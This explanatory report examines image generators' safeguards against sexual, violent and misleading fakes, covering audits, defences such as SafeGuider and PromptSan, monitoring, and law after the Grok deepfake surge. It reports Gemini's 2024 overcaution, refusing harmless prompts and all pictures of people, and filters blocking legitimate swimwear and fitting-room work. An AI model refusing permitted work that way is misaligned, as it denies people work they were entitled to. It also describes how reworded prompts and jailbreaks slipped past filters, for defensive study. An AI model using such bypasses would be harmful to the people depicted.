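CCDH's prompts included armed men outside polling stations, and the first pictures from Grok's generator in August 2024 included some of Kamala Harris and Donald Trump holding guns. These are the closest the election audits come to violence, but none of these scenes requires a wound, so the results don't measure how well a filter recognises injuries.

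The changes in company rules do affect violent pictures, though. A product that blocks every request naming a politician also blocks most requests for a picture of that politician wounded, including those its gore filter would miss. Once the company allows the politician's name, only the gore filter can stop those requests. The looser rules of 2025 may therefore have made violent fakes of politicians easier to obtain, even if no company relaxed its rules on violence. Testing this would require submitting the same violent requests before and after the change.

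Some repeated tests do cover the more serious kinds of image. Reuters tried sexualised edits on Grok in two rounds, only about two weeks apart. In September 2026 OpenAI compared ChatGPT Images 2.0 with its next release on a set of prompts designed to provoke violations. A company's staff can safely and legally examine material that a journalist might not want to create. But OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the rules and ran the grader, so a repeat of the test by an independent group would be valuable.

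None of the election audits tested uploaded photos of private individuals, so a company's improvement on prompts about ballots and candidates is not evidence that private individuals are safer.

### Better pictures at the same failure rate

Early fakes often had visible flaws. When X added an image generator to Grok in August 2024, its pictures had garbled text and unnatural lighting, according to Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024). Two years later, Norden said that the text in the Brennan Center's fakes was especially convincing, and that generators had added government seals and real officials that no one had requested.

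This affects how much harm a safeguard's failures can do. For pictures meant to deceive, a simple estimate is:

convincing fakes = forbidden requests × failure rate × share of the pictures that look real

Suppose users send 1,000 forbidden requests and the safeguards fail on 40% of them, so the model produces 400 pictures. If a quarter of those look real, users get 100 convincing fakes. A newer model whose safeguards fail just as often would give them 300 if three-quarters of its pictures looked real.

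Audits measure this change differently. CCDH ignored unconvincing pictures, so a test like its own would show failures rising from 10% to 30%. A test that counted every forbidden picture would show 40% both times. This choice can greatly affect a score. DreamStudio almost never refused a request but still scored better than Image Creator because so many of its pictures contained obvious errors. With a better model and the same weak filters, it would have scored much worse.

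The audits test what a generator will make, so they don't show how many voters saw or believed such pictures. CJR notes that deepfakes didn't play a large role in the 2024 election after all. By 26 October 2026, NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of 32 false claims about the midterms, but EconoTimes points out that the count doesn't establish how many involved AI.

Sexual and violent pictures can do harm without deceiving anyone. A nude picture may humiliate a woman even if all her colleagues know it is fake, so garbled writing in the background won't protect her. A poor likeness, such as those Grok and Meta AI drew of Zohran Mamdani in 2025, might protect the person depicted. But a later model that has learned the person's face can remove that protection even if the company hasn't loosened any safeguards.

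## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Researchers have published detailed tests of their own defences, mostly on older models that anyone can download. The companies that run the products most people use publish only a few percentages about them. The two sources rarely cover the same defence, so some of the comparisons below are rough.

### Judging the whole request

A language model can check an entire request against a company's written rules instead of scoring how closely it resembles earlier examples. OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 describes the first check on a prompt as a set of text classifiers. Its September card for Images 2.5 describes policy checks by a language model, but does not report their effect separately from that of the other safeguards.

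In OpenAI's test, the older check would have stopped only 47.8% of the forbidden pictures in thinking mode (222 of 464), compared with 77.2% in standard mode. The thinking model avoids making many forbidden pictures by itself, so the ones it still makes probably come from subtler wording.

Qi and colleagues describe another design, GuardT2I, in which a language model translates the numbers from the generator's text encoder back into ordinary language. The filter checks this translation, which should be close to what the generator is about to draw. This should help when the filter and the generator would otherwise interpret a prompt differently.

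A language model needs far more computing power than a word list, and it has to run on every request. It can also block acceptable requests. When OpenAI let its chat model refuse image requests in 2025, false alarms on borderline prompts more than doubled.

### SafeGuider: dropping the unsafe words

A product can also answer a forbidden request with a permitted picture, as ChatGPT now does with its cartoons of election fraud. SafeGuider, which Qi and colleagues presented in October 2025, does this by editing the prompt.

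This defence uses the generator's existing text encoder. The encoder adds a marker at the end of every prompt, and the researchers found that the marker's vector of 768 numbers summarises the whole prompt. They trained a small neural network to convert this vector into a safety score between 0 and 1, using about 80% of a collection of 9,275 harmless prompts, 8,585 unsafe ones in indirect wording and 2,000 unsafe ones containing strings of odd symbols.

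The network learned by reducing this penalty, in which p is the safety score:

penalty = −(average of log p over harmless prompts) − (average of log(1 − p) over unsafe prompts)

A harmless prompt with a score of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to its group's average, while one with a score of 0.1 contributes 2.30. Averaging each group separately prevents the larger group from dominating.

Prompts with a safety score above 0.5 go straight to the generator. For the others, SafeGuider removes each word in turn to find which ones lower the score most. It then tries dropping combinations of words, keeping the six most promising versions at each step, for up to 25 steps. The new prompt should score at least 0.8 and have a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.5.

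A request for a senator on a park bench with a bleeding head might get a safety score of 0.2. Dropping "bleeding" might raise the score to 0.7, and dropping "head" as well might raise it to 0.85. If the similarity to the original request is still 0.6, the generator draws an unhurt senator on a bench. This is a good result for a violent request, but none of SafeGuider's seven categories of unsafe content, which include pornography, violence and harassment, covers realistic fakes of real people. A request for a misleading picture of the senator at a rally could therefore pass unchanged.

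Between 1.34% and 5.48% of indirectly worded prompts got past the safety check, depending on the test set. For prompts with odd symbols, the range was 0.01% to 1.12%. Some of the sets came from methods not used in the network's training. Commercial text filters let through between 2.06% and 99.16%.

Indirect wording was harder to detect because it looks more like ordinary language. Qi and colleagues measured how far each kind of unsafe prompt was from harmless prompts, on a scale where 0 means the two groups are indistinguishable. The distance was 0.993 for prompts with odd symbols and 0.496 for those with indirect wording. Josh McDuffie's prompt for Image Creator used indirect wording.

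Some prompts that SafeGuider flagged as unsafe still led to harmful pictures. On unfamiliar test sets, it removed 82–89% of sexually explicit content and 93–95% of other harmful content. Refusing the flagged prompts would have prevented the remaining harmful pictures, so generating a picture instead is more helpful but carries some extra risk.

SafeGuider produced a picture for every harmless prompt, but a system that edits prompts instead of refusing them will nearly always produce something. If it wrongly flags a harmless prompt, the user may get a picture with something missing. The researchers did include harmless prompts that are easy to misjudge, such as one about bridesmaids' dresses in "nude tones" and one about medical training for gunshot wounds.

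### PromptSan: changing the numbers

In June 2025, Xie, Zhang and colleagues introduced PromptSan in *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (NSFW means "not safe for work"). PromptSan alters the vectors that represent the prompt's words and leaves the generator unchanged. It has two versions.

PromptSan-Modify starts with a text classifier. If the classifier flags a prompt, the software calculates a gradient for each word, which indicates how changing that word's vector would change the risk score. It picks the words with the largest gradients and adjusts them ten times:

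new vector = old vector − 0.03 × gradient

The other words keep their original vectors, which preserves much of the scene. An adjusted vector may not match any real word, so the company might have trouble telling a user what it changed.

PromptSan-Suffix prepares its correction in advance. Xie and colleagues attached 20 adjustable vectors to the end of harmful prompts, generated pictures and used an image classifier to find which vectors most affected the risk of a harmful picture. They then adjusted those vectors using the text classifier. The software adds the finished suffix to any prompt that the text classifier flags. They developed this version because PromptSan-Modify slows generation and can leave a picture harmful even after the altered prompt passes the text check.

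The test of PromptSan's two versions, PromptSan-Modify and PromptSan-Suffix, used 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a website where people share AI pictures. An automated detector found 659 exposed body parts in the unprotected model's pictures, 43 with PromptSan-Modify (a 93% reduction) and 38 with PromptSan-Suffix (94%). The prompts also covered violence, but this comparison counted only nudity. Nearly half of the 659 detections were armpits, bellies or feet, which most products would have no reason to block.

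Xie and colleagues tested harmless prompts using 30,000 captions of everyday photographs. They found that their defence produced pictures about as realistic and as faithful to the captions as five rival defences did. But captions of everyday scenes rarely come near a filter's threshold, so this test is of little use in predicting how the defence would handle a request for a swimsuit advertisement or a battlefield painting.

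### Removing a concept from the model

Some defences alter the generator so that it can no longer easily draw a particular subject. One method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), retrains the model's estimate of the noise so that the word "nude" moves the picture away from nudity instead of towards it.

Xie and colleagues compared PromptSan with four methods of this kind and with Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers generation away from unsafe content without retraining the model. The third column below leaves out the less revealing body parts. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs from real photographs (lower is better), and the CLIP score measures how well each picture matches its caption (higher is better).

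| Defence | All body parts detected | Female breasts, genitals and buttocks | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 659 | 338 | not given | not given |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 369 | 160 | 20.92 | 30.38 |
| Unified Concept Editing | 371 | 176 | 16.09 | 31.29 |
| Concept Ablation | 98 | 41 | 20.68 | 31.28 |
| ESD | 79 | 23 | 14.11 | 30.34 |
| MACE | 77 | 20 | 13.42 | 29.41 |
| PromptSan-Modify | 43 | 21 | 15.16 for PromptSan | 30.70 for PromptSan |
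| PromptSan-Suffix | 38 | 9 | as above | as above |

On the full count, PromptSan-Modify easily beat MACE, the best of the removal methods. On the narrower count the two were practically equal, and only PromptSan-Suffix was clearly ahead. MACE also produced the most realistic pictures of harmless scenes, but its pictures matched their captions least well. Without figures for the unprotected model, we cannot calculate how much each defence reduced quality.

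Qi and colleagues are more critical of defences that change how the model works. They found that models changed in this way often produced images that did not match harmless prompts, such as a simple one about a woman walking on a pavement.

Concept removal, like an outright ban, suits nudity better than violence because many legitimate pictures contain blood. Removing a politician's face from the model would stop it from drawing that politician from a text prompt alone, but the company would have to repeat the removal for everyone it wanted to protect, and a user could still upload a photograph of the person.

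A company could instead remove the unwanted pictures from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Xie and colleagues estimate that retraining Stable Diffusion would take more than 150,000 hours on an A100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and that the new model might still be able to produce such images.

### Would these designs work in ChatGPT?

The main tests of both designs used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. It is a convenient baseline because it lacks built-in safeguards, and anyone can inspect its text encoder. Qi and colleagues found similar patterns in the encoders of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Flux, a newer downloadable model, which suggests that SafeGuider could work on more than one type of image model.

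Consumer products differ from one another in ways that could affect how well these defences work. In ChatGPT, a request may depend on earlier messages, and a chat model may rewrite it before an image is generated. A user can also attach a photo, which a check on the text encoder would not cover. OpenAI could build something like SafeGuider for its own model, but outsiders don't have the access to test whether it would work.

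SafeGuider and PromptSan also depend on a classifier to detect unsafe requests, so they change nothing if a user rewords a request and the classifier scores it as safe.

### Inspecting the finished picture

A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text, can check whether a finished picture breaks the rules. OpenAI's safety reasoning model works this way, and in Images 2.5 it also considers the intent of the prompt. In the April test, with thinking mode on, it caught 76.9% of forbidden pictures, far more than the prompt check did.

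The main drawback of checking finished images is that the company has to make a picture before rejecting it. The user waits but doesn't get the picture, and may not learn why. Stable Diffusion's checker, for example, returns a black square.

The card for Images 2.5 gives results for all the safeguards together, again on prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke violations. The release contains two models, Sunburst and Flare.

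| Type of prompt | Harmless picture (Sunburst) | Blocked (Sunburst) | Forbidden picture shown (Sunburst) | Forbidden picture shown (Flare) | Forbidden picture shown (Images 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Other, including real people | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

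OpenAI blocked most of the sexual prompts, but most of the violent ones produced an image that the grader considered acceptable. That fits the company's looser rules on violence, but it means the violence figure depends heavily on what the grader counted as acceptable.

The differences in the last three columns could be due to chance, as OpenAI acknowledges. The percentages for sexual prompts are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, in which case Sunburst's 0.52% would be one picture and Images 2.0's 2.07% would be four. With one failure in 193, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 2.9%.

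OpenAI gives no separate figure for real people. It grouped "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and requests that included images. The failure rate for Sunburst was higher in this mixed category than for sex or violence, but nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of request were responsible.

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also give no rate for wrongly refused requests, although OpenAI had published one for its 2025 generator. This omission is serious because a company could lower every figure in the last three columns by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November with a newer card, listed on its *Deployment safety* page, so the table describes the previous release.

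Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* reports that the model did as well as or better than Imagen 3 in tests for violence, hate and sexual content, but it gives no numbers for these tests, so a reader can't tell whether either model did well. For Nano Banana 2, a newer model also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind lists filtered training data, safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

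### Google's overcorrection in 2024

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people after it depicted Nazi soldiers as non-white and made similar historical errors. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained on the company's blog that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

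For six months, Gemini refused to generate any pictures of people. The suspension stopped new abusive pictures of people, but it also blocked every legitimate request, even one for a smiling nurse. Pictures of people began to return in late August, at first for paying users and with a newer model, Imagen 3.

Gemini's mistake shows a risk of any defence that edits prompts. Users can see a refusal and complain about it, but they may not realise that software has changed their request. Any edit also needs to fit the context, because a detail that is harmless in one picture can be absurd or insulting in another.

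### Limits on editing photos of people

The strictest limit is to refuse to edit any photo that shows a face. Most companies instead allow ordinary edits and try to block harmful ones. OpenAI checks the photo and the instruction together, but the results in its card for Images 2.5 are mixed, both for requests with photos and for requests involving real people.

The best evidence that such limits can work is the fall in revealing pictures on X after xAI tightened Grok's rules. However, the switch to paying users may have contributed, and Grok's app and website remained much looser.

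Users report that filters also block ordinary images, including some that clothing businesses need. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user complains that the filter flagged a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle, and another reports that it has made the model unusable for swimwear and lingerie advertising. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a developer describes similar trouble with a virtual fitting room, where customers upload photos of themselves to see how clothes would look.

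The virtual fitting room is a difficult case because it replaces the clothes on a real person, which is also what people used Grok to do. A company could allow edits that replace one full outfit with another and refuse those that expose more skin. That would protect people from being undressed, but a shop selling swimwear would need an exception.

### Watching for repeated attempts

Account monitoring can catch a user who keeps rewording a prompt after each refusal. The most detailed monitoring system OpenAI describes is for biological misuse. Reasoning models flag conversations, human reviewers help assess them, and the company suspends some accounts. OpenAI's image checks feed into this system. Its system cards also mention wider monitoring of images, but they describe no equivalent procedure for abusive pictures of real people and give no results.

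A limit on the number of flagged requests can penalise people who make only harmless ones. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests at random, about 5% of people who make 100 of them will get at least five flags. Someone who makes ten abusive requests will usually get nine or ten flags if the filter catches 95% of them. The share of a user's requests that are flagged is therefore more informative than the number, and a human reviewer should look at the requests before the company closes an account.

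False alarms affect some users more than others. A swimwear shop would trigger the same filter repeatedly, and people who write in a dialect that the filter handles badly would be flagged more often. Review also means that the company's staff may read private conversations.

### When a second check adds little

Combining checks helps most when they fail on different requests:

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

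Two checks that each miss 10% of forbidden requests together let through only 1% if they fail independently, but 10% if they miss exactly the same requests. In the latter case, the second check adds only running costs and false alarms.

OpenAI's prompt and image checks fail almost independently. In thinking mode, the image check missed 107 of 464 forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 242. If the failures were fully independent, about 56 pictures would have got past both checks, and 58 did. It makes sense that the checks have different weaknesses, because one relies mainly on words and the other on pixels.

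Two image classifiers trained mostly on pornography would probably both miss a picture of a wounded politician. A company choosing a second filter should therefore test it on the first one's failures. If the first filter misses 100 of 1,000 forbidden requests, a second that catches 90% of all the requests but only 10 of those 100 leaves 90 failures. One that catches just half of all the requests but 60 of those 100 leaves 40.

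Rival products can also share a weakness. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a simple prompt with no explicit request for graphic images produced them on both ChatGPT and Grok.

### Labels and watermarks

OpenAI attaches a record of origin to each picture, using the C2PA industry standard. With Images 2.5 it added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that Google also puts in pictures from Nano Banana 2. The watermark is useful because the record can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or uploads the picture to another site.

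These labels can help a journalist expose a fake or help a platform trace an abusive picture to the product that made it, but only after the picture exists.

### Models that anyone can download

A hosted product runs on the company's computers, so every request has to pass the company's checks. Someone who downloads a model runs it on their own computer and can leave out the prompt filter, the image classifier and the watermark, and the company has no account to suspend. Although researchers tested SafeGuider and PromptSan on downloadable models, users can leave these out too, because both are separate from the generator.

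Concept removal lasts longer, since the change is in the model and comes with the download. But further training can bring back a removed subject, and earlier versions remain in circulation after a developer releases a safer one, because the developer can't recall copies that people already have. Developers can reduce the risk before release by filtering the training data or by not publishing the model.

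Qi and colleagues mention a community, with more than 46,000 followers, devoted to making explicit pictures with Stable Diffusion. A stricter filter in ChatGPT or Gemini does not stop these users. It can still prevent a great deal of abuse, because running a model at home takes some skill and equipment, while Grok let people digitally undress a stranger by replying to a post.

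## Who is responsible when a safeguard fails?

Every abusive picture from a consumer image generator involves a user who asked for it and a company whose software made it. Companies usually blame the user. Microsoft told Fowler twice that people were using Image Creator in ways the company had not intended, and its content policy prohibited users from making anything that could "harass, bully, abuse, threaten, or intimidate" others. In January 2026, X warned through its Safety account that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

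xAI has taken this view to court. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that the company sued a man in July for making sexualised images of adults and children with its chatbot.

### The comparison with photo editors

People have used Adobe's Photoshop to make terrible pictures for decades, and hardly anyone holds Adobe responsible. Fowler had heard people in Silicon Valley ask why Microsoft should be blamed more than Adobe. He answered in The Washington Post that Photoshop never had a button that instantly produced a gory picture. McDuffie, who found the prompt, also thought AI generators were more dangerous because people could use them to make such pictures easily and in large numbers.

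The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. If each one took a skilled person half an hour in a photo editor, making them all would take about 750 people a year of full-time work.

Control matters at least as much as speed. The maker of a traditional photo editor never sees the picture, because the software runs on the customer's computer, while a company that hosts a generator receives every request, makes the picture on its own machines and can refuse. The Photoshop comparison works better for a downloadable model, because its developer loses control of it on release.

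Hany Farid, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Fowler that the cause was "a capitalism problem" rather than a technological one, because companies were afraid of missing the AI boom. Fowler's and Reuters' tests of rival products support his claim that the cause wasn't technological, since better safeguards were available, but the tests can't show why Microsoft and xAI didn't have them.

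The companies have a reasonable argument. Someone who spends an evening looking for words to get past a filter knows the company forbids the picture. No filter catches everything, and a company that had to pay for every miss would probably block many more cartoonists and swimwear shops.

A user can be fully to blame for an image, and the company can also be to blame for leaving a known weakness in place. The strength of the company's excuse depends on how hard the user had to work and what the company already knew. The excuse is very weak if the product creates a fake nude of a stranger in response to a plain request. It is much stronger when someone discovers an unusual wording for the first time, but it weakens every week after the company receives a report.

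### What the companies knew

Microsoft could plausibly say that McDuffie's original prompt surprised it, but not that the reworded versions did, since those still worked more than two months after McDuffie's first report. Its quick response to the Taylor Swift images shows that it could have acted faster.

xAI had less excuse, because its image tool had already been in the news for sexual fakes of Swift four months before the surge on X. The company may not have expected millions of images, but it had good reason to expect this kind of image.

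EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) notes that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

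Vergnolle concludes that xAI removed safeguards, or never built them, for speed, edginess and market value. This is an opinion about motives, and the staffing figures alone can't prove it. But xAI greatly reduced the number of revealing pictures on X within about two weeks of the surge, so it could have done much of that work earlier.

### Whom each law binds

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with intimate images, and different laws place duties on different people. The table shows the main laws as of early December 2026. A "nudification tool" is software that makes a clothed person in a photo appear naked.

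| Law | User | Platform that hosts the picture | Maker of the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US) | Crime to publish an intimate image or threaten to | Must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | No duty as a maker |
| Minnesota's 2026 law | Not the target | Not the target | Fines for offering a nudification tool |
| Sexual Offences Act (England and Wales) | Crime to share, create or request an intimate image | No duty | Crime to make or supply a nudification tool |
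| Online Safety Act (UK) | No duty | Must assess risks, limit illegal content and remove it | Covers only some chatbots |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | No duty | Largest platforms must assess and reduce risks | Only through a large platform or search engine |
| AI Act (EU) | Professional users only | No duty as a host | Must have adequate safeguards |

#### The United States

The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. The law covers computer-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child.

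Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. They had a year to prepare for this duty, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces.

The Act doesn't require anyone to build a better filter. Its ban on publishing intimate images doesn't apply to a user who makes one and keeps it, and its removal requirement doesn't apply to a company that only runs a generator. The Act also defines intimate images mainly by nudity and sexual conduct, so it would not cover many of Grok's pictures of people in swimwear.

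Minnesota holds the makers responsible. On 1 August 2026 it banned apps and websites that let users generate non-consensual sexualised images, with fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and the US Justice Department supported the request. Judge Donovan Frank refused it on 4 September, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). The law remains in force for now.

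California lets people shown in sexually explicit fakes sue those who knowingly make or share them. Since January 2026, they can also sue anyone who knowingly facilitates or recklessly assists such conduct. This might include a company that keeps supplying a service after a warning.

Companies may still invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. That protection applies less clearly to Grok than to a forum whose users upload fakes, because xAI's own software made the pictures and the Grok account posted them.

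#### The United Kingdom

When the Grok surge began, sharing an intimate image without consent, including one made with AI, was already a crime in Britain, but creating one of an adult was not. Parliament had passed a law against creating them in 2025, but the government brought it into force only after the controversy over Grok, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). Since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal to create such an image or ask for one.

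Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the duties that the Online Safety Act places on platforms. Parliament added to these duties in April 2026 with the Crime and Policing Act. According to *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, platforms must now remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report. Anyone who disobeys a final Ofcom decision on such images commits a crime. Ministers also decided to make creating and requesting intimate images "priority offences", according to the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). Platforms have to work to keep priority content from appearing, as well as remove it afterwards. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

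The same Act makes it a crime for individuals or companies to make or supply a nudification tool. It is less clear whether the offence covers a general image generator with weak filters. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* refers to a tool or service that "can generate" such images, which could describe Grok in January, but Osborne Clarke describes the offence as aimed at nudification tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on the new offences, but courts will have to decide which tools are covered.

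Chatbots remain a large gap in the Online Safety Act. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web or sharing the result. If the image is pornographic, the company must check users' ages, but age checks don't protect the person shown. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app, where xAI's limits were weakest. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers extend the rules to AI services, but by June they had not used this power.

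#### The European Union

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. The European Commission enforces these rules and can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services in August 2026, as a search engine. OpenAI now has to assess the service's risks, though it isn't obvious how far this duty extends to the images ChatGPT makes.

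Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X or a closely related system, so X should have included it in its risk reports. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid the duty by assigning its riskiest feature to a sister company.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, now applies directly to makers. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned systems that make child sexual abuse material, and certain systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A maker breaks the law if it intends its system to make such images, as with a nudification app, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever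 is higher, with a lower limit for small companies.

The second condition matters most for reworded prompts. Safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that the company has observed or others have reported. A company has a good defence if a user's wording works once in 200 attempts and the company fixes the problem the next day, but a poor one if the wording works half the time and still works a month after a report. The law sets no maximum failure rate, so regulators will have to decide what counts as reliable prevention. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards.

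The ban exempts edits that don't increase the exposure of someone's intimate parts, so it may not cover a picture that puts them in a bikini. The exemption should protect the virtual fitting rooms that Google's filters have blocked, but it may also apply to much of what Grok made in January. The AI Act doesn't cover people who make pictures at home for private reasons, so national criminal law has to deal with them. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise sharing sexual fakes without consent.

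Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI nudification has barely begun. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

### The proceedings over Grok

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. In February it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age, and X had fixed this.

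Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records no finding so far on whether X broke the law. If Ofcom believes it did, it must publish a provisional decision and let X respond before reaching a final one. It can then fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers whether the companies used personal data lawfully and had safeguards against harmful manipulated images. Ofcom could not examine xAI, which makes the image generator.

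The European Commission opened its investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She argues that if the EU can't enforce its rules in a case involving child abuse material, it will struggle with more disputed content such as disinformation. The Commission also faces pressure from the US government to enforce the Act less strictly.

Bloomberg noted in January that Grok had kept operating in the United States with little government intervention. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI on 14 January and sent it a cease and desist letter two days later. Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico have since sued the company.

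Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January over sexualised images that Grok had made of her. Her lawyers argued that the product was unreasonably dangerous as designed, which places the fault with the maker rather than the users. xAI sued her in Texas, claiming that its terms of service required her to bring any case there.

A group of women brought a proposed class action against xAI in California over deepfakes. In July the judge let them keep their names secret because they reasonably feared retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Both rulings are procedural and don't decide whether xAI is liable.

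More plaintiffs have since come forward. In August, a Wyoming woman joined a lawsuit alleging that Grok made thousands of abusive images from her childhood photo (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*). Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X on 18 November.

### Wounds, insults and free speech

A law that covers only pictures exposing intimate parts would miss some of the abuse alleged in Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint, including a racial slur and the removal of her hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), she alleges that Grok put her in bikinis and lingerie, removed her hijab and wrote the slur on her forehead. She says removing the hijab targeted her religion.

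Even fewer laws cover violent pictures. The fake pictures of a wounded Biden that Fowler described would not fall under the Take It Down Act, Minnesota's law or the AI Act's new ban, because none of them was sexual. New offences that took effect in England and Wales on 6 November 2026 cover images of strangulation and suffocation only if they are pornographic, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026). A violent picture can still be illegal if somebody uses it to threaten or harass the person shown, and a misleading one can be defamatory. These laws apply mainly to whoever sends or publishes the picture, and they don't require the image generator's maker to have a filter.

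Free speech is part of the reason. A sexual fake of a private person contributes almost nothing to public debate, whereas a gory picture of a president may be a protest against a war. In 1988 the US Supreme Court protected a magazine's crude, demeaning parody of the preacher Jerry Falwell, and in 2011, in a case about video games, it refused to treat violent content like obscenity. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against deceptive election deepfakes, one of them on free speech grounds.

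Insults to a whole group are even harder to challenge in court. A caricature of an invented Jewish man doesn't defame a particular person, and American law protects most hateful speech. Britain and many EU countries forbid stirring up racial hatred, so platforms there have some duty to act. In May, X agreed to targets for reviewing British reports of illegal hate and terrorist content faster. It met them, but Ofcom was still concerned in October about how X handled such material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Many of the pictures that Bellingcat and Tom's Hardware described would probably be legal even in Britain, because a picture can be racist without inciting hatred.

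The good reasons for protecting pictures of politicians hardly apply to pictures of private individuals. If a man uses a photo of his former partner to make a realistic picture of her beaten, nobody's political speech is at stake. The laws described here don't give her a right to have it removed within 48 hours, though they would if it showed her naked. A narrow law could cover realistic violent images of private people made to threaten or humiliate them. It wouldn't restrict satire, though courts would have to decide who counts as a private person. Data protection law may already help in Europe and Britain, because it doesn't depend on whether a photo shows nudity.

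### Should a filter failure count as a security flaw?

Microsoft's rejection of McDuffie's bug report was reasonable in one respect. Engineers can often fix a software bug completely, but blocking one wording may leave countless slightly different ones that still get past the filter. A company that paid for every successful prompt would receive many near-duplicates, and might be paying people to make abusive pictures.

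Companies have already solved many of the practical problems of handling security reports. A good security team gives each report a number, assigns it to someone who can change the product, sets a deadline based on severity and tells the sender what happened. Shane Jones complained that Microsoft did little of this for reports about harmful pictures. Companies could handle filter failures through the same process, even if they don't call them security flaws or pay bounties for them.

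Security teams judge a flaw's severity by what an attacker could steal or control. A team handling image reports should instead consider whether the picture shows a real person, how much it could hurt them and how often the method works. A prompt that worked in 18 of 20 attempts is more urgent than one that worked once. The fix should also cover more than the reported wording. After McDuffie's report, Microsoft could have tested a few dozen new wordings of the same request before telling Fowler that it had solved the problem.

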